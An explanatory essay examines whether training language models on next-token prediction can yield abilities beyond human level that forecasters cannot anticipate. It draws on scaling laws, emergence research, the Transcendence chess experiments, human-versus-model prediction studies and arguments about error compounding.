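# Can next-token prediction produce AI systems whose abilities people cannot forecast?

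## What is next-token prediction, and what would it mean to outrun forecasts?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that reads and writes text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of their knowledge comes from next-token prediction, in which developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and adjust its numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. Some researchers argue that this training does not limit models to human ability, and that developers who carry it far enough will produce systems whose abilities nobody can forecast. This argument combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

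### Tokens and loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. After "Mary had a little", a decent model puts most of the probability on "lamb" and divides the rest among all the other tokens. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same line to show how training works. The network is given only "Mary" and predicts the next word. The training program compares that prediction with the real next word, "had", and slightly adjusts the numbers in the network to make "had" more probable. The process then repeats with "Mary had".

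The program writes by predicting repeatedly. It picks one of the more probable next tokens, adds it to the text, and then predicts again from the longer text. It does not always pick the most probable token, because that tends to make the prose formulaic. Continuing a text can amount to answering a question. If the text so far is "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", a good continuation gives the actress's name.

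Developers score the predictions by their loss, which is the model's average surprise at the true next token. The surprise at one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the true token is "lamb". A model that gave it a probability of 0.25 pays −log₂(0.25) = 2 bits, and a model that gave it 0.5 pays 1 bit. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and near-certainty in a wrong one costs a great deal. For a model q and texts of n tokens, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the loss as

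L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

where xᵢ is the i-th token, the bar means "given the tokens before it", and E is the average over texts like those in the training data. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. A model that gives 0.25 to one token and then 0.5 to the next gives the pair a probability of 0.125, which costs 3 bits, the sum of 2 and 1. It follows that a model with perfect next-token probabilities would also have the right probability for every whole document. Statistically, predicting tokens and predicting documents are one task.

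A text can take much more computation to predict than to write. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Anybody can write a sentence like this by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A predictor is given the product first and has to factor it, which is intractable for large enough numbers, as far as anyone knows.

### Pretraining and post-training

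Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction on text from across the internet. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. If you ask a base model to write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, it may simply continue the request. If you instead write that you will now write such a function, it will probably produce the code, because code is likely to come next in such a text.

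Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Developers may fine-tune the base model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They may also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model toward whichever of its own answers earn a reward. The reward comes from human ratings or from an automatic check of a proof or program. Many current models learn at this stage to produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out in tokens before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from size.

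The phrase "next-token predictor" therefore describes how a model was first trained, but explains little about what happens inside it. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this training to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about offspring.

### The power law for loss

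Loss is the quantity that people have learned to forecast. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), its training text or the computation, in some cases across more than seven factors of ten. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the basic form:

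L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to data. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope −α. Researchers extend this line to forecast the loss of a bigger model.

The loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, even to the best reader. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss exactly into two terms: the unpredictability of the next token given the preceding text, and the average distance between the true probabilities and the model's. Training can shrink only the second term, so the first is the floor.

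For MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, Microsoft's researchers fitted L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 · (C/10²²)^(−0.177), where L is the loss, C is the number of operations used in training, and 0.696 is the floor. The excess over the floor is 0.428 at 10²² operations, 0.285 at ten times the computation, and 0.189 at a hundred times. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining excess, so progress on this measure is dependable but takes rapidly growing amounts of computation. *Universal scaling law* (2026) tested a related formula on the same model. It fitted the formula to a series of far smaller models and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints (saved intermediate states), and its forecast of the final loss came within 0.3%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar forecast of GPT-4's final loss, which OpenAI made shortly after the run began,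 using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

These laws are fitted to experimental results, and nobody has proved that they must hold everywhere. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites surveys that found many published estimates hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new computation into larger models, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that later work with a more careful set-up found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate.

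*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured the loss of the base model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on recent text at 0.334 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and estimated the floor at 0.317. If that estimate is right, the model's loss is only about 5% above the floor. Closing that gap could still add important abilities, because a skill can matter a lot while barely changing the average loss. If a skill saves a model 5 bits on one token in ten thousand and nothing elsewhere, the average loss falls by 0.0005 bits per token. That drop would be hard to notice on a graph, even if the skill were the ability to finish proofs. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, that the floor is hard to estimate and important abilities may well appear as models approach it.

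### Four claims that people run together

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, argue that a model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not, much as a seasonal average is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. Investors pay for the next, larger model because loss falls dependably, but no one is sure what that model will do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares this to buying a mystery box. GPT-3 used roughly 20,000 times as much computation as the first GPT, with hardly any change in design, and its ability to learn a practical task from a few examples seems to have been discovered only after it was trained.

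"Unpredictable" covers a lot of ground here. At least four separate claims shelter under it or beside it:

- (a) A predictor can exceed human ability.
- (b) Nobody can say which abilities a larger model will have, or when.
- (c) Abilities arrive in a jump.
- (d) Nobody can predict the particular answers or moves of a more able system.

The literature makes this confusion easy. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and added that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. According to another explainer from CSET, the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though readers generally take both to be part of the idea. Claim (b) is also ambiguous. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023)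 distinguishes predicting what a model of a given size will be able to do from predicting everything that such models could ever do. Someone might find an outer limit on what such models could ever do and still be unable to predict the abilities of a model of a given size.

It is easy to construct cases in which one claim holds and the rest fail.

A model can have superhuman ability that people can still forecast. For example, suppose a model learns multiplication from the ledgers of clerks who each make occasional errors in different places. The most probable next digit is the correct one, so a model that always writes the most probable digit is more accurate than any of the clerks. Its developers may have watched it improve gradually along a curve they predicted in advance, and anyone can work out its answers by doing the multiplication by hand.

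CSET's first explainer describes a real case. In 2017 OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character of product reviews. The researchers later realised that part of the network had become extremely good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. An ability can therefore be unforeseen without being superhuman, sudden or inscrutable. People easily judge the mood of a review, the skill could have grown gradually before anyone noticed, and a reader can usually guess the network's verdict.

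Three-digit addition is an example of a jump. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got it right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%. Schoolchildren can do these sums, and everyone knows what the right answer will be. A jump can also be predictable, as when water boils abruptly at a known temperature.

The last case is chess, where a club player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as a grandmaster. Yet the grandmaster is human, acquired the skill over years, and has the ability everyone expected. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on reasoning about smarter agents, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they could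 predict the result of a game better than the moves.

*AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024), a Reuters report, quotes Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, telling a 2024 conference that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes". The examples in the report concern which moves a system will choose, although the remark sounds like a warning about unknown abilities. They are a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo and the play of strong chess programs, all of which were already known to play their one game well.

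### The argument in numbered premises

The best-known argument against a human ceiling is in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Yudkowsky points out that the internet contains the results sections of scientific papers, news of events that no one foresaw, and prose that people laboured over for days. To predict such text well, a system would need to know more than people needed to know to write it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 piece in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a simpler example. Doctors can record that a patient coughed and later ran a fever without understanding the disease, but a system that must predict the fever from the cough would predict better if it worked out the disease.

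Sutskever made a different argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a network that predicts people well enough has learned what about them produces their behaviour, and could extrapolate to how a person with more insight than anyone who exists would behave.

Yudkowsky's essay also makes the bolder claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several commenters objected that this compares two things with no common scale. Its defenders retreated to a narrower claim, that training keeps rewarding improvement after a system reaches human level. The narrower claim is the better one to build on, and combined with the claims about forecasting, it gives the following argument.

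1. Next-token prediction has no ceiling at human ability. Some text is harder to predict than to write, so a network can go on lowering its loss by becoming better than any person at working out what comes next.
2. Training takes real networks past that level. More computation keeps lowering the loss, and at some point a network can lower it further only by modelling the processes behind the text, in some fields better than any human author did.
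3. The abilities carry over into finished systems. Post-training and reasoning at the time of use draw on what pretraining put there, and may add to it.
4. The power law forecasts loss, and no known method turns a forecast of loss into a dependable list of abilities with dates.
5. Some abilities give no sign of themselves in smaller models and then arrive abruptly, so tests on the smaller models provide no warning.
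6. Above human level, forecasters lose their remaining aids. They cannot work through the system's problems themselves, and human performance no longer serves as a yardstick.

The conclusion is that if developers keep adding computation, they will pass a point after which nobody can predict what their systems will be able to do.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. The conclusion could still follow from the fourth and sixth premises without the fifth, though people would then have more time to notice each new ability as it grew. The first three could all be true of a system whose progress anyone could forecast. The sixth needs support beyond the chess examples, because people can know very well what a system can do without being able to foresee its moves.

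## Does predicting human text limit a system to human ability?

A system trained on what people wrote might seem able to learn only what people can do. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* recalled skilled engineers at Google who held that even an enormous network must stop at human level, since the internet is itself the product of human-level intelligence. In simplified form, the argument is that training adjusts a model until its text matches human text. On this view, a perfect match would be a perfect copy of a person, which could do no more than that person can, so training could at best equal human ability.

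The argument is partly right. If a model has exactly the right probability for every next token and writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities, its essays will be just like human essays, mistakes included, and a thousand of them would get the usual spread of grades. Cao and Vempala prove a related result, that a network with low enough loss writes text which no test of limited size can tell from the original. But this only describes what the model writes when it simply continues a text. It doesn't establish how much a system must work out to get the probabilities right, and Yudkowsky's essay challenges the argument on this point.

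### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Predicting human text can be harder than writing it, because a writer can put down anything, while a predictor has to give a high probability to the particular words the writer chose. In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, a person makes up the nonsense phrase "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", which takes no talent. A mind that heard the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker ever posted online, and gave "mongo" a probability of 20% would need to know the speaker better than any person knows another. If we treat each word as one token, that mind's loss on "mongo" would be 2.3 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for a predictor that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

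People make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to predict which mistake a given person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a person she knows well. Correctly guessing and performing that person's errors doesn't mean she is equally error-prone. This answers the argument that imitating people limits a system to human ability, because a system able to avoid human errors could still produce a page full of them.

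A network also has less time than a human writer, who may spend days on a page. It predicts each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky puts at roughly 200 steps for GPT-4.

Some of these examples are better evidence than others. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that networks and brains both have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce error most. Kulveit divides a person's mistakes into systematic and random ones. The most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the same faulty process that led to it, so the network is still imitating people. Random mistakes are as hard to predict as lottery numbers, and a network would waste capacity by trying. So the nonsense words show only that perfect prediction would take more than human ability, and they give no reason to expect training to produce that ability. Reported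 experiments and the doctors' case histories are better evidence, because a network that worked out how a disease progresses could use that knowledge to predict many documents.

### The factoring example and its other edge

The asymmetry is clearest in a text that gives a product before its prime factors. When the primes are small, the factors are easy to find. After "The prime factors of 91 are", a predictor can try 2, 3, 5 and then 7, which gives 7 × 13.

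The larger number in Cao and Vempala's example, 49990139543, can be factored by trying only the primes up to its square root, which is about 223,585. There are fewer than 20,000 of them, which would be tedious to try by hand but takes a computer no noticeable time. If the writer instead uses two primes of 300 digits each, finding them is still easy, because the writer can draw random numbers and quickly test each one until two prove to be prime. Multiplying them takes far less than a second. But a predictor that tried every possible prime divisor would have around 10²⁹⁷ to get through, and the faster published methods are still too slow to factor a 600-digit product of this kind.

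Yudkowsky gives a second, similar example. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled string and is, by design, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If a web page lists the scrambled string before the original text, the predictor has to reverse the hash to predict the text.

So the training task doesn't limit a system to human ability. A system that factored better than any person would have a lower loss on lines that state a number's prime factors, and training would push toward it if it could. But the same example also includes predictions that nobody should expect any model to make. Cao and Vempala formalize this in an appendix. They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that any fast algorithm factors at most 1% of random products of primes once the primes are long enough. A program that composes the whole line at once can choose the primes first, and it reproduces the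 right distribution of lines exactly and quickly. An ordinary language model writes token by token from left to right, and once the lines are long enough, its output lies at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the right distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If a fast model did much better, anybody could type "The prime factors of m are", with the number they wanted to factor in place of m, and read off the answer. That would be a fast factoring method, which the assumption rules out.

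The loss floor for the end of such a line is zero, because the end follows with certainty from the beginning and a predictor with unlimited computation could work it out. A real model has a loss of about 3.3 bits on each digit that it cannot work out, however long its developers train it. Yudkowsky grants that GPT "obviously isn't going to predict that successfully" for large primes. A task can therefore leave room for improvement far above human level even though every feasible learner stops improving well short of the best possible performance. The factoring example does not show how far above human level a learner gets before it stops improving.

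### What if the text comes in the natural order?

The factoring line is hard to predict because it gives the outcome before the steps that led to it. If it were written as "7 × 13 = 91", predicting the end would require only multiplication. This suggests a better version of the imitation argument. A commenter called titotal made it using chess. Suppose developers train a future GPT on every game humans have played, but no games by computers. To predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would be learning to play as humans do, and titotal expects that Stockfish, a program built to find winning moves, would beat it easily.

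In his reply, Tom Shlomi concedes that if a text lists events in the order in which they caused one another, a predictor that follows the text will do no better than the process that produced it. But a lot of text is in a different order. Many records of games name the winner first, so one could begin with a line naming White as the winner and have the model fill in the moves. Shlomi thinks a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level.

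If a chess model is trained on game records that open with the result, prompting it with "White wins" should improve its play, but a small calculation suggests that the gain is limited. Suppose that in some position masters playing White choose move A 60% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose move B 40% of the time and win 60% of those. Wins with A and wins with B then each make up 24% of all games from that position. Given "White wins", the model should therefore play A and B equally often, which raises its chance of winning from 48% to 50%. But the prompt only reweights moves that humans already play. A strong move that no human has ever considered stays at a probability near zero unless the model has learned something about chess that goes beyond the habits of its players.

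### Asking for someone wiser than anyone

Sutskever's idea of extrapolating to a person wiser than anyone alive also relies on a well-chosen prompt, which asks the network what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. When Patel asked where the network would get that insight, Sutskever pointed to the data from regular people, whose characteristics the network could combine in ways no actual person does.

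Human text plausibly holds enough information for a system to exceed people in some kinds of wisdom. People differ in how carefully they check their work and how many explanations they consider before choosing one, and text contains many examples of both careful and careless thinking. A network that has learned how more care changes an argument might be able to apply a little more care than anybody has shown. It could also put together facts that no one person has read. Published facts can go unexplained for decades. Astronomers had reported the drift in Mercury's orbit by 1859, and Einstein accounted for it in 1915. But wisdom cannot replace missing measurements. No amount of it applied to the books of 1859 would have revealed the structure of DNA, because that took X-ray photographs that nobody had yet made.

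Asking a network for the words of an extraordinarily wise person raises another difficulty. Documents that introduce such a person and report what they said already exist, but ordinary people wrote them, and many are novels. The most accurate continuation of such an opening is what an ordinary novelist would have a genius say. As the network gets better at prediction, it should therefore produce more convincing fictional geniuses. But Sutskever needs it to extend a pattern past the last example, where no training text exists to correct it. A network may well do that, as people do, but low loss does not guarantee it. Conversely, Yudkowsky's actress may know far more than her character and never show it if she plays the part well.

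Sutskever hedged the claim, saying that the extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". In the same interview, he thought it quite likely that the training methods of the time were not quite the final form for generally capable AI. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. So his reply gives a reason to think that the ceiling is above the best human author, but it doesn't indicate how far above.

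### People against models at guessing the next token

People are much worse than language models at predicting human text. This contradicts one part of the imitation argument, because if copying people could at best match their ability, people would be at least as good as models at this task.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, 60 people used a website to work through random passages from the web, guessing the single most likely next token at each point and then seeing the correct one. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. They averaged 29% accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by current standards, beat every player.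 Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they all scored between 26% and 32%.

Guessing the top token is not quite what models train for, since they have to give a probability to every token. The second experiment tried to measure this. The usual score is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as unsure as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the researchers used a trick. They showed 54 people two candidate tokens, one real and one that GPT-2 small had produced, and asked how likely each was compared with the other. If y is the real token after a context c, and r(x, y) is how many times as likely a person thinks x is as y, then the person's probability for y must be

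h(y | c) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y itself. With only three possible tokens, two of them half and a quarter as likely as the real one, this gives 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. The researchers asked only about tokens that GPT-2 small thought plausible and weighted the answers to make up for those they left out. By this measure, too, people did worse than small models.

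The second result is shakier than the first. It rests on 1,640 comparisons and assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. Players could choose only among 11 levels from 1% to 99%, some found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities regardless of what they know about language. The first experiment's weakness is that players had never studied how the software cuts words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though this filter also removes many of the rare names that models can predict and people cannot. Nobody has trained for this game the way professionals train for chess. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat a model the size of GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

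An earlier and widely cited comparison had found that people predicted text better than GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5 (lower is better). Shlegeris and colleagues traced the figure for people to a study in which volunteers rated how human some sentences looked. The figure came from fitting a curve to the ratings for a few weak models and extending it far beyond the data, so it is unreliable.

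Evidence from reading supports the newer result and avoids the problems of the guessing games, because readers do not have to state their predictions. People read a word faster when they expect it. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched people's reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that this relation has since reversed, as better models assign high probability to words that slow human readers down. Oh and Linzen attribute this largely to the models' stronger memory. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", and many readers cannot. Models also keep an exact record of the text so far, so they can copy a name from many pages back or repeat a whole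 passage, which people cannot do.

By 2022, models had already passed people at predicting text, the task they were trained on, but were still worse than people at most of what people care about. GPT-2 could predict text better than its readers and still fail to keep a story coherent. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor must assign the right probability to every possible one, including those that differ only in details that don't affect the meaning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". We care whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives the same weight to "rainy" and "capital". A model can improve enough on such words to be superhuman on average without being superhuman at anything people would pay for. The experiments therefore show that training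 on human text can produce better-than-human performance. They are much weaker evidence that it produces better reasoning, since so much of the advantage comes from memory.

### Reasoning in order to predict people, or by way of predicting them

Kulveit was among the commenters who rejected Yudkowsky's comparison between the training task and being a human, regarding it as something like a category mistake. Part of what a brain does is predict its sensory input, and doing that perfectly would also mean understanding everything that can be understood. A physicist who helps find the Higgs particle is, in a sense, predicting some very complicated sensory input. Neither task is clearly harder to do perfectly. Actual performance doesn't put people or GPT-4 above the other either, since people fail at GPT-4's task and GPT-4 failed at a good deal of theirs.

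Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, argued that we can infer little about a model that is far from perfect from the difficulty of perfect text prediction. He gave the example of a rock paper scissors game in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher that is secure only as long as factoring is hard. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that plays at random still wins a third of its games, without any of the ability that perfect play requires.

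Christiano accepted that a predictor could become much smarter than people in the limit, but raised a question that the loss cannot settle. Does a model do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say? For example, one could ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, or have it predict a person who reasons about the story step by step and take that person's conclusion. If the second method gives better answers, then a good part of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people, which lead to true conclusions for the same reasons they do when people use them. Christiano expected each method to work better in some respects. The direct method can use a great deal of background knowledge that people lack, but copying human steps seemed more useful for most economically valuable work.

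How far the imitation argument holds depends partly on whether a model reasons by copying people's steps or has worked out for itself how the world produces the text. A model that copies steps could still outdo any one person, by working faster or by combining a step from a chemist with one from a statistician, but it would have more trouble with a step that nobody has written down. The second kind of model would not have that difficulty. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy well before training approached the point where copied steps stop being useful, so until then only experiments could show which kind of reasoning a model was using.

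## How far above its training data can a trained predictor get?

Researchers have since built something close to the chess model that titotal imagined, one trained only on human games. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the moves of weak players and then measured how well the networks played. They call it transcendence when a model performs better than the best expert it learned from. Chess suits the question because ratings put people and programs on a single scale.

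### Averaging the experts, or letting them vote

The formal definition assumes k experts, f₁ to f_k. Each expert f gives every possible answer y to a question x some probability, and a reward measures how good each answer is. R(f) is the average reward for answering as f does. A randomly chosen expert answers each training question, and a model f̂ learns from the results. Transcendence means that

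R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer its average probability across the experts:

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards. For example, if three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60 on average. This average can't exceed the best expert's score, so plain sampling never achieves transcendence in this setting, and the imitation argument is correct to that extent.

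Programs that run language models can also sharpen or flatten the probabilities before picking a token, using a setting called temperature. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

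Suppose a chess expert choosing among five moves picks the right one with probability 0.6 and each of the four wrong ones with probability 0.1. A perfect copy that samples from these probabilities is right 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one, and then rescales them to add up to 1. The right move now has a probability of 0.36/0.40, or 90%. A program that always picks the most likely move is right every time. Both improvements come from reducing the expert's errors, without adding any knowledge of chess.

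Two specialists can produce the same five probabilities. Suppose each always finds the right move in a different half of all positions and picks at random among the five moves in the other half. Either specialist alone is right 60% of the time. In any given position, one gives the right move a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.2, so the average is 0.6 for the right move and 0.1 for each wrong move. Choosing the most likely move is again right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both cases and show that sampling at a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the experts.

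Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, so it removes mistakes that differ from person to person but amplifies popular ones. Suppose 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% avoid it. A model that samples moves at those rates avoids the trap 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which reduces this to 0.16/0.52, or 31%. A model that always takes the likeliest move falls into the trap every time.

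### Chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion games people had played on the website Lichess. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters each, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one on games by players rated up to 1300 and one on games by players rated up to 1500. The networks received each game as a string of characters, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and forfeited a game if it could not produce a legal move in five attempts.

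At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first network was therefore about 500 points above its strongest training players, a lead that should give it a score of about 95% against them under the standard rating formula. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed those players.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the first network, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then ruin it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote avoids nearly all the blunders.

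Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data that included stronger players. This evidence is weak, because it comes from only three data sets and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position occurs only once. Still, the explanation would account for why two networks with different training data reached about the same rating, if players' errors stop being random at roughly that rating and start to come from ignorance they share.

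A rating of 1500 is also modest. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1000 would still lose more games than it won against the weakest Stockfish setting in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise.

### Knowledge that no single expert has

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list voting as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources. To test all three, they invented a world of fictional people and places and gave simulated experts incomplete and often partly false knowledge of it. They then trained language models on paragraphs generated from each expert's beliefs. Because the names were made up, the models could not have been trained on these facts before.

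They call the voting effect skill denoising. In one test, each expert had a fifth of the facts right and held false beliefs about the rest, yet a model trained on data from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 are split among many falsehoods, so the true answer gets the most votes.

Skill selection works even when outsiders share the same misconception, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Suppose each of the two chess specialists now supplies 90% of the training examples from their own half of the positions. Even at a temperature of 1, the model is right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92% of the time, compared with 60% for either specialist. The proof about averages does not rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In the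 invented world, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, and models still came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects more closely than writers on the internet do.

Skill generalization is the most ambitious of the three, because no expert knows the answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, and the model is asked where the book's author was born. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these combined questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right kind, scored 20%. The model's accuracy rose above 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate name, because it could then recall the two facts separately.

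Denoising and selection recover answers that somebody has already written, so at best they give a model the pooled knowledge of its sources. That alone would put it well above any individual, since nobody is an expert on cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky at once. Only generalization could take a model past what people collectively know, by drawing conclusions that nobody has drawn. These conclusions still follow from human knowledge, but this is a very loose limit, since every theorem that mathematicians have yet to prove from their usual axioms also follows from things they already accept. How far a model can get depends on how many steps it can put together without making a mistake. Abreu and colleagues also mention "skill discovery", which their framework does not cover.

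### Do small errors add up?

Every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, built a well-known argument against text predictors on this fact. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, about 37% of 100-token answers contain no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 1,000 tokens, only about one answer in 23,000 does. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

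Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. The assumptions that errors are independent of one another and impossible to recover from are open to dispute. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

Errors are not independent if they cluster. A model can get 1% of its tokens wrong and still produce 95% of its 100-token answers without error, if all the errors fall in the other 5% of answers, at 20 per answer. Some clustering is to be expected, because a model that misreads a question will go on to get many tokens wrong, while most tokens in an easy answer carry almost no risk of error.

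A model can also write a wrong line and correct it before giving its final answer. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and about 90% of 100-token answers are correct. If it repairs only half, the figure is 61%. LeCun's formula leaves out this repair rate, which greatly affects the accuracy of long answers. The formula works best for a task with one acceptable output and no chance of revision, such as reciting a long number.

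### What the lowest possible loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala's theorem about tests of limited size also bears on whether errors accumulate. Their tests take a passage and the k tokens after it and return yes or no, for example on whether a sentence is grammatical or a calculation is correct. They prove, roughly, that if developers choose a suitable network size and reach the lowest next-token loss possible at that size, no test below a chosen size can distinguish the network's k tokens from the real continuation by more than a margin, which the developers can set as small as they like. The network has to be larger for a larger k, larger tests or a smaller margin, but not for a longer document.

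The proof shows how any successful test can be used to improve the network. Suppose a test flags 10% of the network's continuations and only 2% of real ones. Making the flagged continuations somewhat less probable brings the network closer to the real text, which lowers its loss. If the test has an advantage of a (here 0.08), the loss falls by at least a²/4k per token. A slightly larger network could make this correction internally. So if a slight increase in size hardly lowers the best achievable loss, no such test can exist. Minimising the loss rules out all such tests at once, without anyone needing to know what they are.

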